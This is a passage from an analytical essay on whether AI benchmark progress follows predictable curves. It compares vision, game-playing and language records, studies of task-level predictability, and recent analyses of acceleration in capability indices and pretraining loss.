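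The near-perfect Atari prediction is partly luck. Extending the same two curves to June 2021 gives about 6,600% for the exponential and 2,030% for the straight line, when the record was still 2,041%. The exponential was almost exactly right 14 months ahead but three times too high 33 months ahead, while the straight line was inaccurate at 14 months and almost exactly right at 33. For the Penn Treebank, both curves are much too optimistic by the end of 2021, predicting 38 and 28 when the record was still 50.1. A curve that levels off would have predicted better, but the early points gave little information about where it would level off.

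### Which claims survive

The three records share a rough pattern but not one precise shape. Over several years, each is closer to constant proportional change than to constant gains in points, but only ImageNet follows an exponential closely. Atari has a steep stretch and a long pause on both linear and logarithmic axes, and the Penn Treebank record fits a straight line and an exponential about equally well until it flattens.

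The order of the rates also stays the same whichever end points one drops, with the Atari median changing fastest in proportion and Penn Treebank perplexity slowest. But we can infer little about ability from this order, because doubling a game score, halving the number of wrong labels and halving perplexity are different achievements.

Some claims about timing are more robust. The largest Atari step came in September 2018 on both axes. The largest ImageNet step in this series came in 2014 in points and in 2015 in proportion, about three years or more before the Atari step on either measure. In language, the largest fall in perplexity came sometime between 2014 and 2016 if models trained on outside text are excluded, and in 2020 if GPT-3 is included.

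The ImageNet and Atari series both begin with the first successful deep network, so they leave out the jump that network made. AlexNet arrived in 2012 and the first Atari agent in 2013. If those are the jumps that matter, vision and reinforcement learning jumped at about the same time, which supports the case for shared timing. However, Atari has no earlier record to show how large its jump was.

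### Does one gain predict the next?

Extrapolating a curve assumes that past gains help predict future ones. Vance (2022), in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, tested this on individual language tasks, using model size instead of date. For each task in BIG-bench and MMLU, Vance compared two gains by DeepMind's language model Gopher, the first from a small version to one with 7 billion weights and the second from there to 280 billion. The correlation was zero, and switching from Gopher to a newer DeepMind model for the second gain made no difference. For Google's PaLM, the first gain explained 4% of the variation in the second.

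Critics blamed noise, pointing out that some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions and that the smaller models were often just guessing. Vance replied that noise alone should produce a negative correlation, because if the middle model gets lucky on a task, the gain up to that model looks too big and the gain after it looks too small.

A short calculation shows what zero means. Suppose each task has its own true gain g, the same at both steps, and chance adds an error to every score. Then

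first gain = g + middle error − small error

second gain = g + large error − middle error

If the true gains vary between tasks with variance v, and each error has variance s², the correlation is

(v − s²) / (v + 2s²)

The correlation is −1/2 when there are no real differences between tasks, zero when v equals s², and +1/2 when v is four times s². A correlation of zero is therefore compatible with real differences between tasks that are about as large as the noise.

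Vance thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel so neatly every time. The critics' explanation doesn't need that coincidence. If each task follows its own S-curve, a task's whole rise can fall within one 40-fold increase in size. Its score is then flat before and after that step, so one gain is almost no help in predicting the other. Converting scores to log-odds left Vance's Gopher result at zero, which counts against a simple ceiling effect but doesn't rule out rapid rises between two widely spaced sizes.

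In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, written for Epoch AI, Owen (2023) tested how well results from smaller models predict the scores of larger ones. The data covered 36 model sizes from 11 designs, across a 100,000-fold range of compute. Owen estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, fitted an S-curve relating scores to loss with the largest models left out, and used the curve to predict their scores. Across a tenfold increase in compute, predictions of overall BIG-bench and MMLU scores were off by an average of 6 percentage points.

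Scores on single tasks were harder to predict. Owen's curves predicted more than half of them with errors below 10%, but missed some badly. Steep rises were hard to predict from models that had barely begun to improve. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. An average over many tasks and model sizes is fairly predictable, even though two widely spaced gains on one task are a poor guide to a third score.

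This favours using broad averages to compare fields, but the main record of progress in vision comes from one test. Owen's curves also plot performance against compute, so using them to predict dates requires a forecast of compute.

### One slope or separate histories?

In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker (2026) proposes as a starting point that AI is at very different levels in different domains but improves at a similar rate in all of them. The best evidence is METR's comparison of domains, in which computer use was far behind software work but doubled at a similar pace. Becker expects abilities such as writing and judgement in research to follow the same pattern, doubling every three to seven months.

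A common pattern is plausible because training on a broad collection of text improves a model at many tasks at once, and companies can then add training for particular kinds of work. Becker also argues from experience that people who distrust straight-line trends tend to find them more accurate than their own guesses. For the years before 2022, one could add that compute grew at broadly similar rates in vision and language, and that similar progress can look different under different scoring rules. Becker calls the idea of a common pattern only a helpful place to start, and doesn't "literally think this is true".

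The argument that the fields have separate histories is based on causes as well as dates. The big Atari gains of 2018 came from agents that learned from many copies of a game at once, while GPT-3's perplexity came from training on a vast collection of text. The two advances were largely unrelated, and changing a graph's axes does not put them in the same year. Growth in compute also produced very different amounts of progress on different tasks, even within language. METR's own comparison includes an exception to the common slope, since Tesla's driving improved far more slowly than software work.

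Becker's mechanism depends on a single training run improving many abilities together. For most of 2013 to 2022, no single run covered games, photographs and text, because researchers in each field trained their own systems. A common slope could therefore be a good first guess for general-purpose models but wrong for that decade.

### Did the trends continue after 2022?

The best systems have saturated many of the old benchmarks, so researchers can't use them to answer this question. They have instead asked whether progress on newer measures has sped up.

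In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on each of four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions of the later data, then added one more observation and repeated this. They chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

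They also selected the data points in four ways, including only record-setters and only the main numbered releases of three companies. In another version, they drew lines between successive records so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data support acceleration but don't establish its form. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. But it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

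Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have focused their training. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. None of the four measures covers game-playing agents or image generators of the kind that set the records before 2022.

A separate Epoch AI analysis shows how uncertain the timing of the speed-up is. The researchers fitted one line, and then two joined lines, to 17 records on the capabilities index from December 2021 to December 2025. The joined lines rise by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards. They have the better AIC, 43.6 against 48.8, despite the penalty for two extra parameters. When the researchers resampled the records, the bend fell anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up ranged from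 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The researchers didn't test a smooth exponential. Becker is more sceptical of the similar bend in METR's trend, noting that about 20 effective data points are too few to reliably distinguish a real break from luck.

The scale could also produce a bend. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so a system's horizon can grow quickly in that range with little gain in ability. This may account for some of the growth in 2024, but not for the later growth, which was all above 30 minutes. In the METR results that Epoch AI lists, the best horizon rose from 39 minutes in December 2024 to 289 minutes in November 2025.

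Combining companies in one line of records could also make progress seem to speed up twice when each company sped up only once, because the line follows whichever company is ahead. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of their pace only in late 2025. The same could happen to a record line for vision or games.

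The trend in a newer series changes at a different date. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures give the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. It fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

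The size of that change depends on the fit. The Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the numbers. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commentator gw offers an explanation specific to OpenAI, which is that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once.

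The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the capabilities index and METR's horizon both accelerated. This is probably because pretraining loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Techkoll, the ability indices showed no matching break when the loss began to fall quickly in 2026. Even for language models alone, the date of the acceleration differs by about two years between measures.
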